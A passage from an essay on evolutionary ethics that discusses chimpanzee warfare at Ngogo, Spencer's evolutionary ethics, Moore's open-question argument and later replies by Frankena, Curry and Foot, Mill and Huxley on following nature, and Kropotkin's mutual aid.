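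The moral also needs a value premise, such as the claim that whatever selection favoured is acceptable. The extra births at Ngogo would then justify the 21 killings, and a human army could defend a massacre by showing that the victors had more children as a result. Few people would accept that now, although some writers in the early twentieth century went further and called war a duty.

A more reasonable premise is that nobody should be blamed for what they cannot help. This premise doesn't depend on biology, but biology matters to whether it excuses killing, because it does so only if people can't refrain. The evidence is against that, since most people never kill anyone, and even chimpanzees usually attack when the odds are heavily on their side. Brian Wood, who led the study of births at Ngogo, says in Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees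 lead to more births* that humans have "an extraordinary capacity to resolve and avoid such conflicts".

Bonobos are far less lethal than chimpanzees, though not as gentle as their reputation. People who say that bonobos show our better nature have already decided that peace is better than killing, and have chosen the ape that fits that value. They don't treat all bonobo behavior as a model for humans. For example, male bonobos usually owe their rank to their mothers' support, but nobody recommends that human careers work the same way.

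Sandel draws a more careful lesson from the split at Ngogo. Chimpanzees have no religion, ethnicity or ideology, yet their community broke apart and fought. Sandel suggests that in human conflicts, too, such differences may matter less than broken relationships, so everyday acts of reconciliation could help keep the peace. The premise that peace is worth keeping doesn't depend on evidence about chimpanzees. The factual inference is weaker, because religion or ethnicity could still play a large part in some human wars even if groups can fight without them. Researchers have to study human wars to learn how much these differences contribute.

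## Spencer's evolutionary ethics, Moore's objection and later answers

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer wanted evolution to support morality as a whole, whereas people who argue from chimpanzees or bonobos usually want support for one conclusion, such as that war is inevitable. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he warned that moral rules were losing the authority of their "supposed sacred origin", and he thought science had to supply a new basis before the old one collapsed.

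### Spencer's argument

Spencer defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends. A seizure isn't conduct, because it has no purpose. In his account, conduct evolves as animals pursue more ends and get better at reaching them. A microscopic creature swims at random, and whether it finds food or gets eaten depends on chance. An elephant finds food from a distance, wades into a river to cool down and brushes off flies with a branch.

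Better adjustment brings more life. Spencer measured life by multiplying its length by its breadth, meaning roughly how much a creature does. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does far more in an hour. If the oyster lived ten times as long and the cuttlefish did twenty times as much, the cuttlefish would have twice as much life. (Spencer gave no unit for breadth, so nobody can do this sum for real animals.)

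Conduct also affects offspring and neighbours. By Spencer's figures, a cod lays a million eggs for every two that reach breeding age, while mammals feed and protect their young. A hawk can raise its brood only by killing small birds, so Spencer counted such conduct as imperfectly evolved. He thought conduct could reach the limit of its evolution only in "permanently peaceful societies", where people live full lives and raise children without preventing others from doing the same. He considered their conduct more evolved if they also help one another.

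His argument from there to ethics has five steps:

1. We call a thing good when it serves its end well. A good knife cuts, and a good house gives shelter.
2. The main ends of conduct are to preserve and enlarge our own lives, our children's and other people's.
3. More evolved conduct serves these ends better.
4. So the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct.
5. This is a reason to approve of it only if life is worth having, and life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain.

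Spencer openly called the last step "an assumption of extreme significance". He believed that everyone accepts pleasure as the test, including pessimists, who condemn life because they think it contains more pain than pleasure. He also asked whether we would still count theft as a crime if having his pocket picked filled a man with joy and brightened his prospects.

The biology is the weakest part of Spencer's evolutionary ethics. He believed in a general advance from the simple to the complex, but natural selection guarantees no such advance. It doesn't lead towards peace either. The Ngogo chimpanzees had more surviving young after they killed their neighbours and took their land, yet by Spencer's standard their raids were imperfectly evolved. He reached his peaceful "limit" by imagining conduct that nobody else's conduct would obstruct, and then calling it the most evolved kind. In effect,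 he defined "evolved" to include his preference for peace. He also used the word to rank living peoples as "lower" and "higher races", although all of them have been evolving for the same length of time and the differences he listed, such as better houses and more complicated trade, are not inherited biologically.

### Poor relief and the dispute over Spencer's harshness

Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864 and opposed state relief for the poor. Many readers have concluded from this that he wanted the weak to die, and his own words gave them some grounds. In *Social Statics* (1851) he described the starvation of the idle and the poverty of the incapable as decrees of "a large, far-seeing benevolence". He thought tax-funded relief did harm in the long run because it allowed people who could not support themselves to multiply.

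Ruse (1999), in *Evolutionary Ethics*, considers the popular picture of Spencer "more well known than factual". He traces Spencer's hostility to the state to his childhood among Protestants outside the established Church, many of them shopkeepers and business people, who thought the state served the Church and the landowners. The dates support Ruse, because Spencer argued against the poor laws in a series of letters that began in 1842, 17 years before the *Origin*. Darwin's theory therefore can't have been his original reason for opposing them.

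Spencer also gave selection a smaller role than his famous phrase suggests. He believed mainly in the inheritance of acquired characters, a theory associated with Lamarck in which parents pass on abilities they developed through effort. On that theory, a population can improve without anyone dying. Ruse reports that Spencer expected the struggle for existence to fade with progress. Spencer detested militarism, and *Social Statics* allows private sympathy to soften the hardship.

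Spencer's policy was still harsh. A destitute widow with no charitable neighbours would go hungry whichever theory of inheritance he held, and Lamarck's theory gave him a reason to let that happen, since relief would remove the pressure to adapt. Lamarck's theory was also wrong. Children may learn thrift from parents who have gone hungry, but they don't inherit it as a bodily trait.

Spencer's readers drew contradictory morals from evolution. According to Ruse, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie thought evolution supported competition, while American Marxists thought it supported socialism. Two American palaeontologists argued that votes for women would violate evolutionary principles. Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued that progress would stop unless women took control. This disagreement doesn't prove that evolution has no moral, since Christians disagree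 about the New Testament too. But several of these writers seem to have held their values before they looked for them in evolution. Wallace, for example, had met socialist ideas as a boy, long before he thought of natural selection.

### Moore's reply to Spencer

The best-known criticism of Spencer is G. E. Moore's *Naturalistic Ethics* (1903), the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Moore chose Spencer because he was the most famous evolutionary moralist, but admitted that he was not "the clearest example" of the error. He thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was a clearer one, since Guyau openly took the expansion and intensity of life as an ideal because nature tended in that direction. Spencer's position was harder to identify because his book seems to contain two theories.

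The first appears at the end of Spencer's second chapter, where he says that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Moore pointed out that the chapter had tried to show only that such conduct is more evolved. Spencer had given no argument that more evolved conduct is better, and seemed not to notice that he needed one.

In his third chapter Spencer makes pleasure the test, which is a different theory. If only pleasure is good in itself, being more evolved can at most be a sign of being good. Spencer would have to show that more evolved conduct always brings more pleasure, but he argued only that it produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain. Moore replied that these two claims are not enough. Suppose we can have 100 units of life with 1 unit of surplus pleasure in each, or 40 units of life with 5 in each. The first option has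 more life, and the life is worth living, so Spencer's two conditions favour it. But it contains 100 units of pleasure and the second contains 200. A person who cares only about pleasure must choose the second, so Spencer seems to have valued the quantity of life for its own sake.

The example of the joyful theft victim gives good reason to think that pain counts against an action, but it doesn't show that nothing else does. Many people would object to a thief who secretly robbed someone too rich ever to notice.

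Moore also attacked the idea that survival is a sign of worth. He wrote that if the Earth cooled and a species we consider far lower outlived us, natural selection could explain that outcome equally well. People had interpreted the Europeans' displacement of North American Indians as the survival of a "higher" race. Moore remarked, apparently with irony, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us," but being able to kill more easily doesn't make the killers better.

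Moore then questioned whether nature tends toward evolution in Spencer's sense of a rise from lower to higher. Natural selection is a law about what happens under given conditions, whereas the rise of humans is a historical event that depended on the right conditions. Under other conditions, the same law would lead to simpler creatures. Several lineages of cave fish, for example, have lost their eyes since their ancestors moved into the dark.

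Moore allowed that people can connect evolution with ethics without making a mistake. Someone might hold that evolution has on the whole brought improvement, but to get guidance from this we would have to work out which changes were improvements, and to do that we must already know what is good. Someone else might hold that more evolved things are usually better, but we could check this only against a list of good things. Finally, evolutionary theory may help us find out what people can achieve and by what means. Moore accepted this last use but noted that evolutionary moralists rarely settled for it.

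### The open-question argument

These criticisms rested on a more general argument from the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. If "good" meant "more evolved", then asking "This conduct is more evolved, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "This man is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" Yet someone who understands all the words can sensibly ask the question about conduct, and may answer no. So "good" does not mean "more evolved".

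Moore believed that every definition of "good", including "pleasant" and "what we desire to desire", would fail the same test. He concluded that "good" stands for a simple property that nobody can define, and compared it to yellow. Physicists can say which light waves make us see yellow, but those waves are not what we mean by "yellow". Goodness mattered so much to Moore because, as Sinclair (2019) explains, he held that all ethical judgements are ultimately about what is good, and that we can define other moral terms in terms of it.

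Teehan and diCarlo (2004), in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*, point out that Moore also used the argument against definitions of "good" in terms of a reality beyond nature. If someone says that "good" means "what God commands", we can still ask whether what God commands is good. Teehan and diCarlo use this against the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had assigned questions of value to religion and excluded science from them. If the argument rules out deriving morality directly from biology, it also rules out deriving it directly from theology.

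Anyone who wants to use evolution as a guide must also choose what "good" means. If it just means "more evolved", then "more evolved conduct is good" means only that more evolved conduct is more evolved, which gives nobody a reason to do anything. If the sentence is meant to guide us, "good" must mean something more, and the writer has to argue for it. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thinks that Moore caught some naturalists in an inconsistency but did not refute naturalism itself. That is a fair description of Moore's treatment of Spencer's second chapter, where "good" seems to mean "more evolved" in one sentence and to express ordinary praise in the next.

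### The errors that share a name

Writers now use "naturalistic fallacy" for so many mistakes that the accusation is unclear until they explain it. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, counts eight. PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* separates a claim about moral concepts, a claim about moral properties and a claim about what follows from what. For judging arguments from evolution, the following distinctions matter most:

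| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False definition | "Good" means "more evolved." | The expressions have different meanings. |
| Missing premise | Sharing food helped our ancestors survive, so we ought to share it. | Nothing in the premise says that survival, or anything else, is good. |
| Appeal to nature | Jealousy is natural, so it is acceptable. | Many natural things, such as smallpox, are bad. |
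| Denial of an unwelcome fact | It would be terrible if men were inclined to violence, so they are not. | How bad something would be is no evidence about whether it is true. |

Moore objected to a false definition of "good". Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" concerns arguments that lack a premise linking the two. An appeal to nature usually has such a premise, that whatever is natural is acceptable, but the premise is false.

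Teehan and diCarlo examine an appeal to nature that tries to avoid the charge. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Levin argued that homosexual acts use parts of the body for something other than what they evolved for. He said that evolution makes it rewarding to use our organs for their evolved purposes, so people who use them otherwise will probably be unhappy. His argument relies on the value premise that happiness is worth having, rather than going straight from biology to a moral conclusion. That premise is reasonable, but the factual claim is weak. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and has no general tendency to make anyone happy. Teehan and diCarlo add that some people find other kinds of sex, or no sex at all, more rewarding, and for them Levin's own premise supports the opposite advice. Levin also made an exception for celibate priests, though they too leave the supposed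 natural desire unfulfilled.

In 1978 the microbiologist Bernard Davis introduced the term "moralistic fallacy" for the denial of unwelcome facts. This denial often depends on the same premise as the appeal to nature, as it seems to have done for some of Hrdy's critics. People who give up the premise can look at the evidence calmly, because what they find can't oblige them to approve of anything.

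### Frankena's objection and the comparison with water

In 1939 the American philosopher William Frankena objected that Moore had assumed what he needed to prove. The fallacy Moore described is treating two different things as one. But a person who defines "good" as "pleasant" believes there is only one thing, with two names. Until Moore shows that there are two, he can't call the definition a fallacy. Frankena suggested the name "definist fallacy", because on Moore's own account the mistake is defining the indefinable and has little to do with nature.

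Moore meant his open question to supply the proof, but a question can seem open even when the definition is right. A child who easily recognises circles may still wonder whether a closed curve with all its points equally far from a centre is always a circle, though it is by definition. Moore's defenders can reply that the child soon stops wondering, while people who have thought about goodness for decades still find the question open. That is evidence against the definition, so the argument doesn't simply assume its conclusion. But it isn't proof, because some correct definitions may be very hard to see.

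Later philosophers found a way to accept that the question is open and still identify goodness with something natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes moral naturalism in the broad sense as looking for a place for ethics in the natural world without adding non-natural or supernatural facts. This doesn't require "good" to be synonymous with a description of a natural property. In 1700 an English speaker who knew what "water" meant could not have known that water is H2O. Even today someone can understand both terms and ask whether they refer to the same stuff. They do, but chemists learned this by experiment rather than from the meaning of "water". In the same way, "good" and some description of a natural property might refer to the same property although they differ in meaning.

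Nuccetelli and Seay report a consensus that Moore's argument fails against naturalism in general, though philosophers often uphold it against the kind that relies on the meaning of moral words. A follower of Spencer could therefore stop defining "good" as "more evolved" and say instead that being good and being more evolved have turned out to be the same property.

The follower would then need evidence that goodness is a particular natural property. Chemists identify water with H2O because doing so explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. If goodness is a natural property, that property should at least fit the things we call good after careful thought. Being favoured by selection doesn't, since selection has favoured both nursing infants and killing them. A property such as meeting people's needs fits much better. But then conduct is good because it meets needs, and it would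 be just as good if those needs had come from something other than selection.

The comparison with water has also met an objection from the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. In the early 1990s they imagined a planet much like ours whose people also use "good" to guide their actions. Suppose that our use of the word turned out to follow whatever produces the most happiness, and theirs to follow whatever respects certain rules. If we approved of sacrificing one person to save five and they refused to do it, we would seem to disagree. But if "good" worked like "water", we would be talking about different properties and would not really be disagreeing. Naturalists have replied, but the case makes it harder to treat moral terms as ordinary names for things that science discovers.

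### Curry's ethics of evolved desires

Oliver Curry starts instead from Hume, who held that we get our goals from our passions and use reason to work out how to reach them. Hume called passions moral if they promote the common good, as sympathy and love of family do. Curry adds that natural selection explains why we have them. Animals do well by helping relatives, sharing work, returning favours and settling disputes without fighting, so he suggests that moral values are the immediate goals of our adaptations for cooperation.

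This view doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone, the step Hume questioned. In Curry's example, a person wants to punish cheats and learns that Derek cheated. The desire and the fact together imply that this person ought to punish Derek, but the fact alone does not. Curry also rejects the appeal to nature, because he thinks a passion, however natural, is moral only if it promotes the common good.

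Critics say that Curry has explained why people have moral values but has not justified them. He answers by comparing moral goodness to sweetness. Humans evolved to enjoy sugary food because sugar supplies energy. It makes no sense to complain that this explanation leaves open whether sugar is *really* sweet, because there is no sweetness apart from how things taste to us. According to Curry, there is likewise no moral goodness apart from human psychology. To justify our deepest values, we would need a further value to judge them by, and reasons have to stop somewhere. Hume had made this point with the example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give.

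Curry is right that reasons run out at some point under any theory of ethics. The comparison with sweetness is less convincing. Two people who disagree about whether a drink is sweet may simply taste it differently, but people who disagree about slavery don't usually explain their disagreement that way. Curry can reply that we also criticise some desires on the basis of others, as a dieter resists sugar because they want to be healthy. A slave owner who already feels some sympathy might come to condemn slavery in this way, but Curry would have to accept that one who feels none would have no reason to.

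A second difficulty is that the common good can mean different things. Curry notes that Hume used several phrases for it, including "the general interests of society" and "the good of mankind", and these can conflict. The simulations of Choi and Bowles suggest that selection could favour helpfulness within a group together with hostility to outsiders, and a successful raid may serve the general interests of the raiders' society. Curry has to count the victims' interests as well to condemn the raid. Most of us would agree with him, but selection did not settle whose interests should count.

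(Curry also claims Moore as an ally. He reads Moore as saying that goodness is only something in the mind. That is hard to square with a passage in *Principia Ethica* where Moore imagines two worlds that nobody will ever see, one beautiful and one filthy, and judges that the beautiful one is better.)

### Foot's natural goodness and the infanticidal langur

Philippa Foot, an Oxford philosopher, thought that a moral judgement about a person has the same form as a judgement about a plant or an animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains the theory in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she builds on the work of her student Michael Thompson. In her theory, we understand a living thing by comparing it with the characteristic life of its species. "Bobcats breed in the spring" describes that life, and remains true even if some bobcats don't.

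Some features do a job in this life and others don't. A peacock's tail attracts mates, so a peacock without one has a defect. Foot thought that the blue patch on a blue tit's head did no such job, so that a blue tit without it was merely unusual. (She seems to have been unlucky with this example. Biologists reported in 1998 that the patch reflects ultraviolet light, which humans can't see, and that it appears to affect the birds' choice of mates.)

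Foot then applied the same pattern to people. Humans depend on one another and need a way to commit themselves to doing things for each other, and promises provide one. A person who breaks promises therefore has a defect, just as an oak with shallow roots does. We can blame the person, unlike the oak, because the person's defect is in the will.

The infanticidal langur is a hard test for this theory. Hrdy told Nautilus that a male who takes over a troop has only about 27 months on average to father young. Killing the unweaned infants helps him do so. Foot judges animals by what contributes to survival and reproduction in the life of their species. It seems to follow that a new male who spares the infants is defective, in the same sense as a peacock without a tail.

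Foot could dispute this description of langur life. Observers at some sites have seen no infanticide, and mothers and old females fight to protect the young. If langurs' characteristic life includes both the killing and the resistance to it, it is unclear whether a male who spares infants has a defect. But this reply also weakens the theory, because a standard that gives no clear answer for langurs may give none for people. In *Species Natures*, Lewens (2020) raises the more general problem that the evidence doesn't settle what a species' nature is.

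Foot could instead accept that a good male langur kills infants, and add that this gives humans no reason to approve. That is reasonable for langurs, but Foot also says judgements about humans have the same form. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, describes critics who ask what would follow if infanticide or hostility to strangers had helped human ancestors to reproduce. Some of the evidence these critics cite is disputed, but Moosavi thinks better evidence wouldn't rescue Foot, because we don't believe that the value of justice depends on what biologists discover about our ancestors.

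Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, makes a similar objection without relying on extreme cases. He argues that biologists have the best account of what a feature is for, which is the effect for which selection favoured it. Deer evolved to be swift, but only up to the point where extra speed would do more harm than good, for instance by reducing their energy reserves. Selection should likewise favour honesty only up to a point, because someone who never keeps promises will find no partners, while someone who always keeps them will miss the gains from cheating people who can't retaliate.

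In the earlier example of direct reciprocity, cooperation was advantageous only when the chance of another meeting was above one third. On those figures, a well-functioning human would keep promises to a neighbour and break them to a traveller with a 10 percent chance of returning. Millum says that by this standard we might have to criticise people for being kind to strangers. He concludes that "functions well" and "is morally good" are different judgements.

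Foot's defenders answer that her theory never applied the biologist's standard to people. She wrote that "human good is not the same as plant or animal good" and that choosing not to have children is no defect. Humans act for reasons, and she thought this changed what counts as living well. In her last published essay she discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland, in what is now the Czech Republic, who let the Nazis execute him rather than join the SS. He gave up his life and any children he might have had. Foot thought his choice was rational and good, and that any theory of rationality that denied this must be wrong.

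Micah Lott, one of her defenders, argues that humans characteristically pursue any goal by reasoning about it, so we learn what is good in a human life by reasoning well. We can't learn from biology whether a reason is a good one. A man who moves in with a woman and her baby can consider whether killing the infant is justified, which a langur can't do. The langur's behaviour is therefore no model for him, even if a similar impulse once spread among his ancestors. *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* (Lott 2012) also defends the theory against critics who think Darwinian evolution rules it out from the start.

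The reply saves Foot from endorsing infanticide, but Moosavi points out that it makes two of Foot's claims hard to reconcile. Foot held that natural goodness is part of nature and that moral goodness is one kind of natural goodness. A standard set by biology would be part of nature, but its results might be immoral. If practical reason sets the standard instead, the results should fit our moral judgements, but it is no longer obvious that the standard comes from nature. Jessy Jordan accepts that Foot's standard doesn't rest on what is typical in nature, but denies that this is a weakness. Moosavi thinks Foot's followers still have to show what moral goodness has in common with the goodness of roots and tails, and that they can't do so without biology.

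Even if they fail, much of Foot's practical reasoning can still hold. Human infants are helpless for years, and adults need to be able to rely on each other's word. These facts bear on how we should live if we care whether people get what they need. Foot thought that a person who doesn't care about this reasons badly as a human being. The langur example doesn't refute that claim, but describing how a species lives doesn't establish it either.

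## Huxley and Kropotkin on cruelty and mutual aid in nature

Spencer and Foot both hoped to find a standard for human conduct in the living world, but many Victorians saw mostly cruelty there. Their phrase for it, "Nature, red in tooth and claw", comes from *In Memoriam*, a poem Alfred Tennyson published in 1850, nine years before Darwin's *Origin*. Tennyson was mourning a friend who had died at 22, and he had been reading geologists on extinct species. He describes a man who trusted that love was "Creation's final law", although nature "shriek'd against his creed". Tennyson was troubled by whether a loving God could have made such a world, but he drew no lesson about how people should treat each other.

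### Darwin's struggle and the parasitic wasp

Darwin wrote in the *Origin* that he used the term "struggle for existence" in "a large and metaphorical sense" that included one being's dependence on another and its success in leaving offspring. Two hungry dogs struggle over food, but mistletoe also struggles, in this sense, with other fruiting plants to attract the birds that spread its seeds. The plants don't attack each other, and the mistletoe does well by feeding the birds it depends on.

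Still, readers had some reason to come away from the *Origin* thinking of battle. Stephen Jay Gould points out in *Kropotkin Was No Crackpot* that Darwin's examples favoured that reading. Darwin had taken from the economist Thomas Malthus the idea that populations outgrow their food. He compared nature to a surface packed with ten thousand wedges, where a new wedge can get in only by forcing another out.

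Darwin was also troubled by the ichneumon wasps, whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. On 22 May 1860 he wrote to Asa Gray, an American botanist and Christian who supported his theory, that there seemed to be "too much misery in the world". He could not believe that a kind and all-powerful God had deliberately created these wasps to feed as they do. But he was also unwilling to conclude that the whole universe was the result of brute force, and told Gray he was "bewildered".

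The wasp matters to ethics because people who believe a good God designed every animal may think natural behaviour has some moral authority. If nobody designed the wasp, the way it feeds is neither an example to follow nor morally wrong.

### Mill's dilemma

John Stuart Mill asked what people could mean when they told each other to follow nature. He answered in the essay *On Nature*, written in the 1850s and published in 1874, the year after his death.

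"Nature" may mean everything that exists or happens, including what people do. The advice to follow nature then rules nothing out, because nobody can fail to follow it. A poisoner relies on the laws of chemistry just as a pharmacist does. "Nature" may instead mean only what happens without human interference, such as ploughing a field or wearing a coat. Mill argued that following nature in this sense would be foolish, because the whole point of acting is to change what would otherwise happen.

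Imitating nature would also be wicked. Mill wrote that nearly everything for which we hang or imprison people is among "nature's every-day performances". Cold, hunger and disease constantly kill innocent people, often slowly, and a person who deliberately did what an earthquake does would be a mass murderer.

Mill objected that people who want to copy only nature's better parts, such as the care of parents for their young, have never said how to tell which parts are meant as a model. Anyone who prefers parental care to earthquakes is already using a standard other than nature. He still thought people should study nature, since we can't change things without knowing how they work. His dilemma has less force against Foot, who used "natural" in a third sense, for whatever makes a living thing a sound member of its species.

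### Huxley's wolf and deer

The biologist T. H. Huxley, known as "Darwin's bulldog" for his defence of evolution, reached a similar view through zoology. In *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888), he compared a wolf with the deer it hunts. The deer's body is well made for escape and the wolf's for pursuit. He argued that if we praise nature for helping the deer, we must blame it equally for helping the wolf. Huxley thought the praise and blame cancelled out, so nature was "neither moral nor immoral, but non-moral".

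Huxley's conclusion that nature is morally neutral is better than his argument that it equips both sides. A man who armed both sides in a fight for his own amusement would not be morally neutral. Huxley himself compared the animal world to a gladiators' show, and people who put on such shows deserve blame. Nature is blameless because nobody arranges the fighting between animals.

Huxley also rejected the idea that later progress makes up for the suffering. He asked what good it does Eohippus, a small early relative of the horse, that millions of years later one of his descendants wins the Derby. But he didn't think nature was malevolent, since people get great pleasure from things they don't need for survival, such as music.

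In Huxley's account, early humans lived like other animals, in a "war of each against all" outside the family. Society began when some of them made peace, and unlike nature it has a moral purpose. But population growth keeps threatening to bring the war back. He imagined an island of perfectly virtuous people who grow exactly enough food for themselves. If ten more people arrive, someone has to go short of food, however just they all are. Britain then had 36 million people and was adding more than 300,000 a year. Huxley expected the struggle to get worse for as long as people multiplied without limit.

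He was wrong to treat this multiplication almost as a fixed drive. British couples had already begun to have smaller families. By the 1930s women in England and Wales had about two children each, down from nearly five in the 1870s.

Huxley put his conclusion most strongly in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He called the struggle for existence and the survival of the best adapted the "cosmic process", and the growth of sympathy, law and self-restraint the "ethical process". He said society makes moral progress by "combating" the cosmic process, not by imitating it or running away from it. Against Spencer and others who wanted evolution to support morality, he pointed out that immoral feelings had evolved too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He thought evolution might explain how people came to have both kinds of feeling,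 but that it gave them no reason to prefer one to the other.

Huxley's listeners could reasonably ask how, if not from evolution, they could know what is good. Nine days after his lecture, the Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* complained, with reason, that he had not made his ethical assumptions "fully intelligible". He compared moral judgement to the sense of beauty, and said that explaining the origin of that sense would make it no stronger or weaker. This suggests that he trusted moral intuition, but he gave little argument for trusting it.

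### The garden

Huxley's best-known image for his ethics is a garden. It comes from the Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), a long introduction he added a year after the lecture. He described a patch of the Sussex downs that had recently become a walled garden. Outside the wall, plants compete for space and the ones that suit the conditions survive, while inside, the gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants he wants, giving each one room and protecting it from frost. He can still improve his plants by keeping the varieties he likes, which is how wild kale became cabbage, so progress doesn't require a struggle for existence. If he stops work, the weeds come back, and in a century or two little but the foundations will remain.

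Huxley then imagined an administrator who runs a colony of people in the same way. The administrator ends the struggle among the colonists by giving everyone enough to live on. The population grows until there is no more room, and an administrator who consistently followed the gardener's method would then remove the surplus people, starting with the sick, the old and the weak. Huxley rejected this, partly because he thought nobody was wise enough to choose. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could pick out the future good citizens from a hundred children under fourteen. He also thought that people who got used to removing the weak would lose the sympathy that holds a society together.

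Huxley was much less careful about the people his imagined colony would displace. He set it in a country like eighteenth-century Tasmania, and its administrator begins by "extirpating and excluding the native rivals", including people. British colonists destroyed most of Tasmania's Aboriginal population within a few decades of settling there in 1803. Huxley compares the administrator to a gardener, who has to decide which plants are weeds, but the analogy offers no way to decide whose good a society should serve.

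### How a product of evolution can oppose it

Reviewers soon found a puzzle in the lecture. If human beings are products of the cosmic process, so are their morals, and it seems odd that the process should oppose itself. Goslee (2004), in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, quotes a reviewer in *The Athenaeum* who asked whether the ethical process was part of the cosmic one and, if not, where it had come from. According to *Jungle versus Garden*, a guide to Huxley's writings, the Catholic biologist St George Mivart was delighted by the lecture and took it as support for his own view that evolution could never have produced ethics.

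In the Prolegomena, Huxley traces conscience to the affection between parents and children, and above all to the human tendency to pick up other people's feelings. People judge one another by their sympathies, and each person learns to judge himself by the sympathies of others. To the objection that one part of nature cannot logically oppose another, Huxley replied, "I am sorry for logic". He gave the example of the Forth Bridge, which is a product of nature in the sense that natural creatures built it, yet is strained by every breeze.

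He was right, because "nature" has the two senses Mill distinguished. A garden is natural if the word means everything that exists, but artificial if it means only what happens without human work.

The American philosopher John Dewey thought Huxley had still described the conflict wrongly. Dewey (1898), in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, argued that Huxley's gardener uses one part of nature to control another, rather than fighting nature itself. The vegetables may be foreign to that plot, but they are natural, and so are the water and sunlight.

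Dewey argued similarly about the word "fit". Fitness depends on conditions, which for human beings now include laws, customs and other people's expectations, so "the unfit is practically the anti-social". He imagined the leader of an early tribe arguing against killing its sick and aged members. The leader says that caring for them would use up food, but would help the tribe survive by teaching it to plan ahead and making its members loyal. Dewey thought the real moral conflict was between old habits and new circumstances. He considered an impulse such as anger neither a sin nor a virtue, but something people must adapt to the life they now lead.

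This explains how evolved creatures can resist some of their impulses, but Dewey moves too quickly from "fit" to "good". The farm boy whom Foot admired, who died rather than join the SS, was badly fitted to the society around him. Dewey can reply that fitness includes being ready for future changes, and he praised reformers who give up public approval for a cause. But the Nazis also had plans for the future, so we have to know which future is worth having before we can know which one to fit ourselves for. Dewey is also no longer using "fit" in the biologist's sense, since a sociable person may have no descendants.

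### Kropotkin in Siberia

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian prince who became an anarchist and lived for many years in exile in England, thought Huxley had misdescribed nature. His book *Mutual Aid* (1902) began as a series of replies to Huxley's 1888 essay. In it he described what he had seen in the 1860s, when he explored eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria as a young army officer. He saw weather as the main killer of animals there. Early October snow could make an area as large as France and Germany impassable for grazing animals and kill thousands of them. Kropotkin had read Darwin and looked eagerly for competition between animals of the same species, but rarely found any. Where animals were plentiful, he saw them living in flocks and colonies. On the Amur river, tens of thousands of deer gathered from a vast area to cross at the narrowest point before the deep snow came.

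Others shared Kropotkin's view. In 1880 the zoologist Karl Kessler told a congress of Russian naturalists that mutual aid contributed more to the progress of a species than mutual struggle did. Gould, drawing on the historian Daniel Todes, explains that many Russian biologists distrusted Malthus because they lived in a huge, thinly populated country where cold and drought were more obvious threats than crowding.

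Kropotkin collected examples from across the animal kingdom:

- Burying beetles lay their eggs beside small dead animals. When one beetle finds a mouse too big to bury alone, up to ten others join it, and he reported that they did not quarrel over who would lay eggs there.
- At the Brighton Aquarium in 1882, he watched horseshoe crabs push at one that had fallen on its back. They were still at it more than two hours later.
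- A hungry ant can ask a nestmate for food, and the nestmate brings up a drop from its crop, a storage pouch ahead of the stomach. Other ants may attack one that refuses.

Kropotkin concluded that animals with habits of mutual aid are "undoubtedly the fittest", because they survive better and become more intelligent. He also thought these habits were the root of ethics. A man who runs with a bucket to a neighbour's burning house often doesn't know the neighbour, so Kropotkin attributed this to an old instinct of solidarity rather than love. He thought the higher moral feelings were built on that instinct. He admitted that his book showed animals in too favourable a light, but thought this was necessary after so much talk of pitiless struggle.

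### What later biology kept

Biologists now accept Kropotkin's main point, that helping can be a way to succeed in the struggle for existence. They have also worked out when helping does this, for instance among close relatives or partners who meet repeatedly. Gould faults Kropotkin for sometimes writing as if mutual aid evolved for the good of the species. But Kropotkin often did explain how it benefits the individual animal, which is the kind of explanation the theory of natural selection requires.

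Some of Kropotkin's examples have not held up well. Later observers found that burying beetles commonly fight over a carcass until one pair controls it, and that the parents eat some of their own larvae when there are too many for the food. The crabs he described may have been helping, but crabs trying to climb over an obstacle could look much the same. Ants do share food, and Hamilton's rule can explain this because the workers of a nest are closely related in most species.

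Kropotkin also overlooked competition without fighting, like that between the strains of bacteria in a flask. He thought that hard winters could only weaken a species. Suppose that 10 percent of a herd of deer have inherited thick coats, and that 60 percent of them survive each winter but only 40 percent of the others do. If the survivors breed equally well and their young resemble them, the thick-coated share rises to 14 percent after one winter and 46 percent after five.

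Huxley's biology needs correcting too. No known human ancestors lived as solitary fighters outside the family and then agreed to form a society. Our closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, live in communities, so our ancestors were probably social long before they were human. Huxley partly recognized this in the Prolegomena, where he says that human society began, like that of bees, because cooperation helped its members to survive.

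### Williams's witch and de Waal's chimpanzees

George C. Williams, an early advocate of the gene-centred view, thought that Huxley had judged nature too leniently. Goslee reports that in 1988 Williams argued that the cosmic process was immoral and not merely amoral. In *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw*, the historian Sherrie Lyons (2009) quotes his description of nature as "a wicked old witch". Huxley knew about wolves and parasites, but Williams also knew about infanticidal langurs and genes that spread while harming the animals that carry them. Hamilton's rule had made even kindness in animals look like favouritism towards relatives. Williams called human morality an "accidental capability" that selection had produced "in its boundless stupidity".

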